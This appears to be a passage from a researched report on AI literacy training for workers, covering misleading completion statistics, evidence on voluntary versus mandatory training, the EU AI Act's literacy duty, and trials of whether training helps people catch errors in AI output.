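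For a single employer, the natural starting group is the whole workforce. The UK Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025) invited civil servants to take an AI training programme. The first part takes 15 minutes, according to *Part 1* from HMRC, the UK tax authority. National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training* reports that 13.2% of HMRC's employees had completed it, or about 9,500 of 72,258 people. This rate is far below Malta's 54%, but it counts everyone who never opened the module. It is also more useful to an employer who wants to know how many staff have had any instruction.

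### How official counts mislead

In April 2020, during the first pandemic lockdown, England's Department for Education launched the Skills Toolkit, a web page linking to free online courses. By 24 January 2021 the department had counted 162,320 registrations and 30,254 completions, an apparent completion rate of 19%. But *Revealed*, by Camden, a reporter for the education newspaper FE Week, showed that each provider decided for itself what to count.

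FutureLearn required learners to mark more than 90% of a course's steps as done, attempt every test question and score over 70%. On Learn My Way, a set of lessons in basic computer use, a learner completed a course by clicking one of two buttons at the end. Corndel, a training company, recorded a completion when someone spent three minutes on one component of its financial management course.

The three-minute rule attracted the most attention, but it hardly affected the total because Corndel's course supplied only 178 of the 30,254 completions (0.6%). The button on Learn My Way probably had a much larger effect, since that programme had the most registrations and completions.

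Courses are hard to compare because they have different rules for what counts as completion. FE Week's *Top 20 most popular Skills Toolkit courses* lists 243 completions from 3,614 registrations (7%) for a FutureLearn course on presenting your work, and 2,204 from 3,575 (62%) for a Google course on digital marketing. Google's course may have held people's attention better, or Google may have used an easier rule, but the table doesn't show which.

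The registration figures were no more reliable. Some registrations were only visits to a web page, possibly from abroad. Corndel's course had 8,090 official starts by November 2020, but the company said it didn't track use of the material, as Camden reported in *Registrations for DfE’s £1m ‘skills toolkit’*. A minister gave Parliament figures that implied more than 20,000 new starts in four days, but the department couldn't confirm the jump when FE Week asked about it.

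In *Use of unpublished data during Parliamentary Questions*, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official figures in the UK, objected to the use of unpublished numbers in Parliament and asked the Department for Education to explain the data's limits more fully. Later that month the department added a warning that a completion might mean only that someone had opened the material, as Camden reported in *DfE admits official Skills Toolkit completion data may just be starts*. The department stopped publishing the figures after May 2022 because not all providers were sending in their data. The last totals were about 256,200 registrations and 51,700 completions, according to Camden's *Skills toolkit platform launched in lockdown is under review*.

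### A target in people and a count in courses

AI Skills Boost, the British government's current programme, aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) raised the target from 7.5 million, according to its *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026). DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) measures progress in completed courses rather than workers, and reports 1,001,147 completions between June 2025 and January 2026. A person who completed four courses counts four times, so the total could represent nearly a million people or a quarter of that.

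The count covers courses from basic AI literacy to machine learning engineering, including those that the 11 industry partners, among them Google, Microsoft and Accenture, gave their own employees. It also includes the civil service programme with the 15-minute opening module. DSIT withholds any breakdown by partner or course as commercially sensitive. Some of the partners' staff would surely have trained anyway, so even an exact count of people would overstate how many trained because of the programme.

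The programme's expected value depends on whether completions count people or courses. DSIT estimates that the programme could add more than £7.5 billion a year to the economy. This assumes that 10 million workers, who produce about £77,000 a year on average, become 1% more productive. If the government reached 10 million completed courses and each learner had taken four, there would be 2.5 million trained workers and the same calculation would give about £1.9 billion. DSIT calls its estimate highly uncertain, and the 1% is an assumption rather than a measured effect of the courses.

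Newer figures cover registrations on the AI Skills Hub, the website that lists the courses. It had 55,952 registered learners on 19 March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 65,965 on 24 April, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The second figure came from a minister's reply to an MP who had asked how many individuals had taken courses and how the department tracked them. The minister also repeated the figure of a million courses and promised an update, but didn't answer either question.

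Registration is an especially weak sign of training on this site. Patel found in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’* that visitors must create an account before they can see the catalogue of more than 590 courses, so someone who looked around and left would still count as a registered learner. About 60% of the courses charge a fee, although nearly all of those from Microsoft, Google and Amazon are free.

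The government plans to evaluate the Hub. Its proposed measures include platform use, surveys about improved skills and employability, and productivity gains within organisations.

India publishes figures for more of the stages. *No AI skills gap assessment; 47.6% of PMKVY's AI candidates certified* (Business Standard, 2026) gives government figures for training in AI-related job roles under a national skills scheme. By the end of June 2026, the scheme had enrolled 53,449 people, trained 39,104, assessed 28,345 and certified 25,466. The certified group is 48% of those enrolled, 65% of those trained and 90% of those assessed. Quoting only the 90% would leave out most of the losses, which came before the assessment. Some of the people counted as losses may still have been in training.

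Completion figures are little guide to what happens afterwards, and governments often don't track learners after they finish. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) tracks employment after its longer career transition programmes. Of 8,000 people who completed one in information technology, 44% found a new role within six months. The ministry generally doesn't track employment after short courses, because they are meant to help people in the jobs they already have. That is a sensible reason not to count new jobs, but we still don't know whether the learners do their existing jobs any better.

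### Who finishes, and does it matter if the rest leave?

Defenders of MOOCs argue that low completion rates are mostly harmless, because many learners take what they need and leave. People open free courses for many reasons. An accountant who wants to know what an AI agent is, for example, can watch one video and leave satisfied. The SAP data fit this account quite well, because people who opened over half of the German material without earning the full record outnumbered those who earned it.

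The argument is weaker for people who planned to finish. In the Harvard and MIT surveys, 82% to 88% of learners who said at the start that they intended to complete a course didn't. Some will have found that the course didn't suit them, and stating an intention in a survey takes little effort. But roughly half of the people who had paid for the chance to earn a certificate also didn't complete the course, and most of them presumably wanted the certificate.

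People's reasons for leaving also count against the defence that they leave once they've learned what they needed. Hügle and colleagues cite reviews of MOOC research in which learners dropped out because they lacked time, felt isolated or didn't have the background knowledge to follow the material.

Less advantaged learners seem more likely to leave early, though the evidence is patchy. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente note that in early MOOC research, learners with signs of higher social and economic status persisted longer and earned more certificates. In their own data, which group learners by country, 1.5% of 2017–18 registrations from the most developed countries led to a certificate, compared with 0.5% from the least developed.

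Money probably explains some of that gap. In 2012–13, the least developed countries were slightly ahead, at 6.3% against 5.2%, and they fell behind over the years when learners began paying for certificates. The early learners from poor countries were also a small group, with only 12,616 registrations, and may have been unusually determined. A country's level of development is also a crude proxy for a learner's own education.

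Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente cite similar findings about American college students: they usually do worse online than in person, and those from low-income families or whose parents didn't go to college have the most difficulty. Workers on a one-hour AI course are in a different position, so the findings apply to them only by analogy. The recent official counts don't help much. When a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of the AI Skills Hub's users came from digitally excluded groups, the minister's reply didn't give the proportion.

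Whether leaving an AI course early is harmless depends on what the learner came for. Someone who wants to know how to attach a spreadsheet to a prompt can tell when they have learned it, but it is harder for people to notice that they lack the skill to check AI output. The purchasing assistant could open a course, learn to write better prompts, skip the part on reviewing output, feel the time was well spent, and still send on the report with the 14% figure in it.

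## Do volunteers gain the most, and would compulsory training do better?

In an experiment in an American call centre, the new hires most likely to turn down help gained the most when they got it. This is evidence against the economic case for voluntary training, which assumes that workers know what they need, so those who would gain most sign up and the rest save their time. The finding could support compulsory training, but a large hospital trial shows that people can get little from training they didn't ask for.

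### Selection on gains

Selection on gains is a link between how much a person would gain from a programme and whether that person joins it. The link is positive if joiners would gain more than decliners, and negative if they would gain less. A short formula shows why it matters:

average gain over everyone = (joiners' share × joiners' average gain) + (decliners' share × decliners' average gain)

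Suppose an employer with 1,000 staff plants 20 errors in AI-written reports and counts how many each person catches. If the employer offered an optional course, 600 people would take it and 400 wouldn't. All the numbers here are invented.

| Average errors caught, out of 20 | Joiners (600) | Decliners (400) | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 12 | 8 | 10.4 |
| Gain for those who take it | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
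| After an optional course | 13 | 8 | 11.0 |
| After a course that everyone takes | 13 | 12 | 12.6 |

The average gain over everyone is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 4) = 2.2 errors. Suppose the employer first runs a pilot, in which it asks for volunteers, gives a random half of them the course and compares the two halves. The pilot correctly shows a gain of 1 error, but only for volunteers. If the course has to add 1.5 errors to be worth its cost, the employer will drop it, even though it would have been worth its cost across the whole staff. If joiners gained 4 and decliners gained 1, the average over everyone would be 2.8, and the pilot's estimate of 4 would be too high.

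A cruder evaluation can mislead in a different way. An employer who compared takers with non-takers only after the optional course would see 13 errors against 8, and might credit the course with the whole difference of five, although a difference of four existed before the course started.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats each person's gain as fixed. A worker who attends only because the employer insists may pay less attention than a volunteer, so the decliners' gain of 4 might fall to zero if training were compulsory.

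### A call centre that tried both

For *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues ran an experiment in 2019 at a company whose agents sell television, internet and phone subscriptions to people who call in. The agents' sales are unusually easy to compare because software sends each call to the next free agent at random, agents work alone, and the company records each agent's daily sales. Commission makes up more than a third of the median agent's pay, so new hires had good reason to improve.

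New hires, about 23 years old on average, train together in groups for two weeks. The researchers assigned whole groups to one of two arms. In the mandatory arm, staff gave randomly chosen new hires a mentor without asking whether they wanted one. In the voluntary arm, staff described the programme on the first day, and each new hire wrote down privately whether they wanted to take part. The researchers then drew lots to decide which of those who said yes got a mentor. The mentors were experienced colleagues who had no authority over the new hires and didn't know which arm their partner was in. Each pair was supposed to meet during working hours for half an hour a week for four weeks and fill in a worksheet.

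| | Mandatory arm | Voluntary arm |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of new hires | 21 | 31 |
| Agents | 264 | 327 |
| Declined to take part | nobody asked them | 55 (17%) |
| Got a mentor | 127 | 155 |
| Eligible, but got no mentor | 137 | 117 |
| Effect of a mentor on daily revenue | +18.6% | none detected |
| Effect of a mentor on revenue per call | +11.9% | none detected |
| Average share of possible meetings held | 74% | 64% |

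The revenue effects cover each agent's first two months of taking calls. A gain of 18.6% is large for about two hours of conversation, given that an experienced agent at this company is only about 30% more productive than a new one. About 45% of the gain remained in months three to six, which suggests the agents had learned something, although the later estimates are less precise.

The people who declined brought in about 31% less daily revenue than volunteers who had lost the draw for a mentor. Age, marital status, sales experience and personality did little to predict who would decline. The best predictor was the recruiters' interview score. An extra 0.1 on its scale of 0 to 1 went with a chance of declining that was 7 percentage points lower.

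The decliners got no mentor, so nobody could observe what they would have gained from one. Sandvik and colleagues instead used the pattern of refusals in the voluntary arm to estimate who in the mandatory arm would have refused if given the choice. A mentor raised revenue by 38% among the third of agents most likely to refuse, and by about 7% among the rest. This is negative selection on gains, although the 38% is a rough figure, with a margin of error from about 5% to 80%.

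The formula implies that this can explain roughly a third of the difference between the arms. If 17% of agents would have gained 38% and everyone else nothing, the average gain would be about 6.5%, compared with 18.6% in the mandatory arm. Sandvik and colleagues think the other two thirds most likely come from framing, meaning that people put less into a programme when the employer presents it as optional. Agents in the voluntary arm did hold fewer of their meetings, even though all of them had asked for a mentor. But the worksheets from the two arms were similar in length and in how much they dealt with sales skills, and the researchers call the evidence for framing suggestive.

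Their explanation has also changed. The working paper, *Should Workplace Programs be Voluntary or Mandatory?* (2021, revised in 2022), found no sign of framing and named selection as the most likely reason for the difference. Both versions report a clear gain in one arm and none in the other, but the cause is less settled, and it affects what an employer should do. If it is selection, the employer needs to bring in the people who stay away, whereas if it is framing, even the volunteers would do better with a firmer invitation.

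Sandvik and colleagues tested several other explanations. Agents without a mentor did about as well as 217 new hires in groups that never heard of the programme, so feeling passed over doesn't seem to have lowered their sales and made mentoring look better than it was. They also did as well as people hired before the programme began, which suggests that mentoring didn't replace help colleagues would have given anyway. Mentoring had no detectable effect on how long people stayed, and the gain in the mandatory arm remained after correcting for agents who left.

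The design has a flaw that those tests can't fully remove. In a pilot stage, the researchers assigned one office to the mandatory arm and another to the voluntary arm. They had planned to rely on later hires, but the company hired 276 eligible agents instead of the expected 619, so they kept the 315 from the pilot. For more than half the sample, comparing the arms therefore also means comparing two offices. The researchers found no difference in effects between the two stages. Within each arm, whether an agent got a mentor was random in both stages.

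"Mandatory" is also a strong word for that arm, since 18 of the 127 agents who got a mentor in it have no recorded meeting. It was closer to automatic enrolment than to compulsion, and it doesn't show how agents would have reacted to a threat of discipline.

Mentoring 127 agents cost the company about $97,000, including sales the mentors lost while in meetings, and brought in about $536,000 in extra revenue over six months.

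### What carries over to AI courses

The point about pilots carries over best to AI training, because it depends more on arithmetic than on call centres. A provider that tests an AI course on people who signed up for it learns how the course affects those people. The smaller that group, the less the provider can infer about everyone else. In the call centre, 83% of new hires said yes when someone asked them in person. At HMRC, only 13% of staff had completed the first part of the civil service's AI programme. If only 13% of a workforce would ever join, a pilot on volunteers would measure none of the decliners' gains, which have 87% of the weight in the formula.

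The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI training. A mentor can hear that a new agent always stumbles at the credit check and explain that step. A self-paced course gives everyone the same lesson, and nobody expects the learner at a set time. An employer can also see within weeks whether sales revenue has gone up, but an AI error that nobody catches doesn't show up in the records until it causes trouble.

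People who decline an online course may also differ from those who decline a mentor. In earlier interviews at the same company, some agents said they found it intimidating to approach more productive colleagues. A course taken alone doesn't require that, so it might attract some of the workers who would refuse a mentor. Lack of time is also a much stronger reason to decline a course taken at home than it was to decline the call centre's meetings, which the company put into people's schedules. A worker who declines because of a second job isn't necessarily bad at checking AI output.

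Sandvik and colleagues' own survey of 3,191 American employees is another reason for caution. When ongoing training was voluntary, 28% of the workers whose employers offered it didn't take part. Across the programmes in the survey, graduates and older workers were slightly more likely than average not to take part. Much of graduates' overall lead in training comes from the jobs they hold, so the workers who decline training when it is offered aren't necessarily the least educated.

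### Optional tutoring

The nearest parallel to a free online course with human support comes from schools. In *The Inequity of Opt-in Educational Resources*, Robinson, Bisht and Loeb (2025) studied a school system that offered students free, on-demand online tutoring. Only 19% of students ever used the platform. Just 12% of students who had failed a class with a D or an F ever logged on, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California, and students who were doing well were twice as likely to.

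The researchers then ran a trial with 4,763 students to test whether messages would increase use. Messages to students alone made no difference. Messages to students and their parents together raised use by 46%, but use started so low that most students still never logged on. An employer's reminder emails are more like the messages that went to students alone, though a line manager might play a part similar to the parents'.

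The trial examines who joins, but not who would gain. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026), a separate analysis, estimates larger benefits for students who had mastered less of the material beforehand. Together, the two studies suggest the same negative selection as in the call centre, since the students who were furthest behind used tutoring least and had the most to gain from it. But the studies cover different students, and the second is a statistical estimate without random assignment. It also estimates slightly smaller benefits for poorer students, so it would be too simple to say that the disadvantaged gain most, even though being poor and being behind in a subject often go together.

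### The case against compulsion

Workers already do a lot of training they didn't choose. The OECD describes much of today's adult training as driven by compliance or safety, and as too often reactive. Of job-related courses, 42% last a day or less and another 40% last no more than a week. In Finland, Ireland, Italy, Norway and the Slovak Republic, health and safety makes up a quarter or more of job-related training. Norway is also the country where low earners train almost as much as high earners, and compulsory safety days may be part of the reason. If so, compulsory training can make attendance more equal without doing much to build the skills workers need when their jobs change.

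A compulsory AI course could easily become another item of this kind, an hour of slides followed by a quiz and a tick in the personnel system. But the OECD's data don't show that such courses are useless. More than three quarters of adult learners rate their training as at least moderately useful.

Training against phishing, the fake emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link, is a closer guide. It tries to teach people to suspect plausible text while they are busy with something else, which is much of what checking AI output requires. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California. The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link in a fake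 email landed on a training page with either tips or an interactive exercise. In the control group, the link led to an error message.

The training groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a fake message about their Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about holiday policy.

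More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 24% ended with a click on the button that marked the training as complete. The rate was the same whether or not people had seen the training before, so boredom with repetition doesn't explain why it was so low. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fall for a later email than people who got one and didn't finish it. The exercise may help those who finish it, or careful people may be more likely both to finish exercises and to avoid suspicious links. People who finished a page of tips had no such advantage, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

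Staff could close these pages, so the trial is mainly evidence about training people didn't ask for. The hospital also required all employees to take an annual computer security course, but on average only 84% were up to date. Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently employees had taken the course and whether they clicked on a fake email. There was no untrained group for comparison, so this could also mean that the course's benefits lasted more than a year. That seems unlikely, because earlier studies found that the gains from security training fade within months.

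Other research that Ho and colleagues cite is no more encouraging. Lain and colleagues (2022) followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found no benefit from similar training, and some signs of harm. In a smaller 2024 study, the same researchers and two new colleagues found that people who got the training did no better afterwards than people who got only an email warning of consequences for failing again. According to Ho and colleagues, this recent work also suggests that phishing training works no better when it is mandatory or when people are rewarded for it. That is the most direct evidence here against compulsory online courses.

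Attention may explain why unrequested mentoring worked in the call centre when unrequested web pages did so little in the hospital, but the jobs, skills and pay also differ, and no trial has compared the two kinds of training directly. Of the agents who got a mentor without asking for one, 86% met that person at least once, and a meeting is harder to leave after ten seconds than a web page. A self-paced AI course is much more like the web page. An employer can make people open it and click through to the end, but the record won't show whether they read it.

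The objection people raise most readily to compulsory training is that employees will resent it, and the evidence on this is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees spoke well of phishing exercises, and other studies in which the exercises caused stress or made people tired of warnings. The call centre's new hires showed no obvious resentment, but they were in their first weeks in the job and getting help that could raise their pay. An experienced lawyer might resent a compulsory course on what a chatbot is.

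### Working time and who should attend

A one-hour course for 1,000 employees takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one full-time employee's work. A compulsory course takes an hour from every employee, including a roofer with no use for AI and an engineer who could teach the course. With the invented numbers from the start of this section, training the 400 decliners would take 400 hours and add 1,600 caught errors across the 20-error test, while training the 600 joiners would take 600 hours and add 600 caught errors. If the decliners gained nothing, the employer would have wasted their 400 hours.

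Paying people for their time removes one good reason to decline training, but 17% of the call centre's new hires still declined help offered in paid, scheduled hours. Pay doesn't guarantee attention either, as the hospital staff who closed the training page show. If the workload stays the same, paid training takes time from other work, and a nurse with patients waiting will click through it as fast as possible. None of these studies compared paid with unpaid time, so they can't show how much difference pay makes.

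Employers could also require the course only for people who need it. Sandvik and colleagues suggest that managers may be able to identify who would benefit most from help by seeing who refuses it. That would stop working once workers learned that refusing brought extra attention from a manager, because many would then say yes and do the minimum.

Testing everyone and training those who do badly is more open, but one short test would miss a lot of people. In the hospital, about 10% of staff clicked on a fake email in the first month, and 56% had done so at least once by the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided seven fake emails in a row and fell for the last one. A worker who catches one planted error in an AI-written report may miss the next, so the employer would have to make the test longer or repeat it.

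### What EU law requires

The European Union has tried to make employers responsible for AI literacy, and in 2026 it weakened the rule. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and to deployers, which use them, including ordinary companies whose staff use AI tools at work. From 2 February 2025, both had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who used AI on their behalf, according to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025).

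Even this version did not oblige any worker to take a course. In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, listed formal or standardised training among the things that Article 4 did not require. Employers didn't have to issue certificates either, and could rely on internal records of what they had done, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy*. But the European Commission warned in its guidance, *AI Literacy*, that simply asking staff to read an AI system's instructions might not be enough.

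In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the duty, as Digital Watch reported in *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The Parliament and the Council, which have to agree on EU laws, kept a duty but softened it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff. The measures must still take account of people's knowledge, experience and education, and the setting in which they use AI. A new sentence adds that employers need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

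This text is in force as of December 2026, according to the European Union's Official Journal, which published the regulation on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. National authorities had been due to start enforcing Article 4 on 3 August, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As*. The stricter wording therefore lapsed a week before any regulator could have enforced it, so nobody will find out whether it would have made employers train more people or train them better.

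An employer who emailed staff a link to a voluntary course that hardly anyone opened would have struggled to argue, under the old wording, that staff had reached a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the new wording, the link is arguably a measure that supports AI literacy, even if few people follow it. Sending everyone the same link may still fall short, because the measures have to take account of what different people already know. It is unclear how strictly authorities will interpret that clause. The amended law also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, which may settle some of this.

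In the law's preamble, the legislators argue that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden on smaller companies, and that AI literacy should be a priority whether or not there are penalties. The law leaves employers much of the freedom that workers have when training is voluntary, which raises the same question about who will use it. The companies that do more than the minimum may be the ones whose staff already check AI output well, but no study has yet tested this.

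## Does AI training teach people to catch AI errors?

AI training can change how people question an AI system, but there is little evidence that it helps them catch errors. Some trials suggest the opposite. Most of the research is on school pupils, medical students and doctors, so it applies to office workers only by analogy.

### What the courses cover

In England, the free courses in the AI Skills Boost programme follow a standard set by Skills England, a government agency. That standard, the *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026), lists six skills a course must cover before its learners can earn a badge. Four are about getting AI tools to do things: writing clear instructions, using the tools for routine tasks, using simple software that automates work, and adjusting a tool's settings. The fifth is understanding the risks. The sixth is analysing information with AI tools, which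 includes recognising patterns and trends, checking outputs for accuracy, and spotting errors.

The benchmark sets no hours, so any estimate of the time spent on checking is rough. If a course gave the six skills equal time and split the sixth skill evenly into its three parts, the two parts on checking would take about 11% of the course (1/6 × 2/3). Writing instructions and adjusting settings would together take 33%. Counting everything about risks as checking would raise checking's share to 28%.

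Checking got even less attention when DSIT launched the programme in January 2026. Describing the benchmark that day, Phil Smith, the chair of Skills England, highlighted the risks of AI, prompts and settings, simple AI dashboards, and the automation of routine tasks. The badge is meant to assure employers that its holder can use simple AI tools safely, but the benchmark doesn't require learners to find an error in actual AI output.

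OpenAI gives checking more room, at least on paper. The table sorts most of the topics that OpenAI lists for its three workplace courses.

| Course | Getting work out of the AI system | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Foundations | Prompting, giving context | Output review |
| Applied AI Foundations | Choosing inputs, models and tools | Checkpoints, human review |
| Agents and Workflows | Giving context, defining outputs and boundaries | Reviewing results, identifying where human judgment is needed |

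AI Foundations also covers responsible use. If its four topics got equal time, output review would take 15 to 19 minutes, and prompting and context together would take about twice as long. In the two later courses, checking makes up roughly two fifths of the topics.

Counting topics is a crude method, because a course could build checking into every exercise or cover it on one slide. It also doesn't measure whether learners get any practice at finding errors. A purchasing assistant can learn that figures need checking, and even mark the right place for a human review in a workflow, without ever having tried to find an error such as a 14% that should be 4%.

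### Trained doctors and planted errors

The most direct test of trained people is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.), a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Their training was five times as long as OpenAI's three courses together and covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

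In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave each physician six written patient cases and 75 minutes to diagnose them. Each case came with advice from ChatGPT-4o, which the physicians could consult or ignore. They could also use their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the advice as ChatGPT wrote it. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Three reviewers, who didn't know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

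Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, while those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. The first group also listed the right diagnosis first more often, in 90.5% of cases against 76.1%. Although the advice was optional, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

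The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

The trial's main limit is that every physician in it had taken the training. It shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to errors in AI advice, but not whether the training made them less vulnerable. Physicians without the 20 hours of training might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30.

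The study also had no group that worked without AI, which makes the 14-point gap harder to interpret. A physician who spots an error and rejects the advice shows no automation bias but gets no help on that case, while a colleague in the other group gets good advice. Some of the gap may therefore come from the lack of good advice rather than from automation bias.

An earlier trial by the same team suggests that access to a language model helps trained physicians a great deal. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians took AI training, and the researchers then randomly chose which of them could consult a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups spent about the same time on each case.

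The averages in the error trial imply a score of about 62% on the flawed cases, again assuming that the groups did equally well on the sound ones. That is well above the 42.6% that trained physicians scored without AI advice in the other trial, but the comparison is loose because the cases may have differed in difficulty. It's also hard to tell from these numbers how many physicians believed the errors and how many rejected them and then struggled on their own.

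The effect may also not be specific to AI. A physician might do just as badly after reading a mistaken referral letter, and no group in the trial got the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. If the weakness is general, a course that has physicians practice questioning diagnoses from any source is probably more useful than one that teaches how language models work.

The earlier trial's abstract ends with a call for AI education, but the trial couldn't test the value of education either, because both groups had received it. The nearest comparison is an American trial from 2024, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises. The American trial recruited 50 physicians by medical specialty rather than by AI training. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored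 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

The Americans therefore gained about 2 of the 16 points that the model could have added. In Pakistan, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they gained 27.5 of a possible 39 points. Training may partly explain why the Pakistani physicians gained a larger share, but the American physicians started from a much higher score, and the trials also differed in place and timing. If training did lead the Pakistani physicians to follow the model more closely, it would have helped them when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong, which is consistent with both the gain in the first trial and the loss in the second.

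### What happens when researchers randomise the training

One of the first experiments to measure the effect of generative AI training by giving it to only some people took place in 2023, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without AI, another used OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after an overview of prompt engineering, which means writing good instructions for the AI.

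Some of the consultants had to use interviews and financial data to make a recommendation about brand strategy, a task on which GPT-4's advice was often wrong. According to Harvard, 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the overview. Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

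The overview group's extra loss of about 11 points is less certain than the loss from using GPT-4 itself. If half of the 758 consultants did this task, split into three equal groups of about 126, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly 7% of the time. The overview taught people to use the tool, not to check its output. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result is a reason to be wary of courses that mostly teach prompting, because people who have just learned to use a tool well may expect its answers to be better.

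In a later trial, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a lesson that did cover AI's limits. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The full text explained how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The control text was only a general introduction. Students spent about four minutes on the full text and one minute on the control.

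The students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT that looked trustworthy. Four of the answers were wrong. A student who rejected ChatGPT's answer had to choose another from the remaining options.

| | Full text (19 students) | Control text (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted ChatGPT's answer when it was wrong | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected ChatGPT's answer when it was right | 36.8% | 19.1% |
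| Right decisions about whether to accept, out of 8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The rise in rejecting right answers was statistically significant, but the difference in accepting wrong ones was well within the range of chance. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling which answers were wrong. The trial had too few students to rule out a useful effect. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the true change in overreliance could be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13.

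Across both groups, the students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but went on to find the right one only 22 times. The puzzles came from a competition for 13- and 14-year-olds, so the mathematics wasn't beyond them. Similarly, a report is still wrong if an employee rejects an AI system's cost figure but replaces it with another wrong one.

Some earlier trials had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 trial by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and a 2021 trial by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning about unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. These trials used simulated AI systems. People may trust a familiar chatbot differently, and changing that trust may take more than a short text.

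The most encouraging result comes from a longer lesson that included practice. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 in a French middle school, described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. The pupils learned why language models make mistakes and discussed common problems in the models' answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

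Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils didn't know that half of the prompts left out important information. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

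Their final answers improved much less, from an average of 10.3 to 11.4 out of 20. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker than the others, the workshop's effect would look larger than it was.

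The workshop is some evidence that practice can change what people do with an AI answer, but it didn't teach pupils to verify facts against outside sources, which the purchasing assistant would need to do with the supplier's invoices. The French pupils practised for two hours, while the Estonian students read for four minutes. The two studies also differ in age group, task and design, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from practice.

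### Self-rated knowledge and actual behaviour

Training reliably makes people feel they know more about AI, and researchers often measure only that feeling. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tutorial also changed how people behaved.

The researchers recruited American adults online in December 2025 and kept 274 of them in the analysis. A random half took a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which they played the part of a language model in training. These participants chose the most likely next word, imitated example answers, and picked the response that would earn the higher reward. The tutorial also showed how a model can learn stereotypes and manipulative techniques. The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

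All participants then interacted with a chatbot that tried to influence them. Depending on the scenario, it asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money without naming a specific cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. Participants knew the payments were simulated.

People who had taken the tutorial rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 points against 51.4 on a scale from 10 to 70. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower, a reduction that was only just statistically significant. In the scenario without a cause, where 32.4% of the control group paid, that reduction in odds would lower the share to about 22%.

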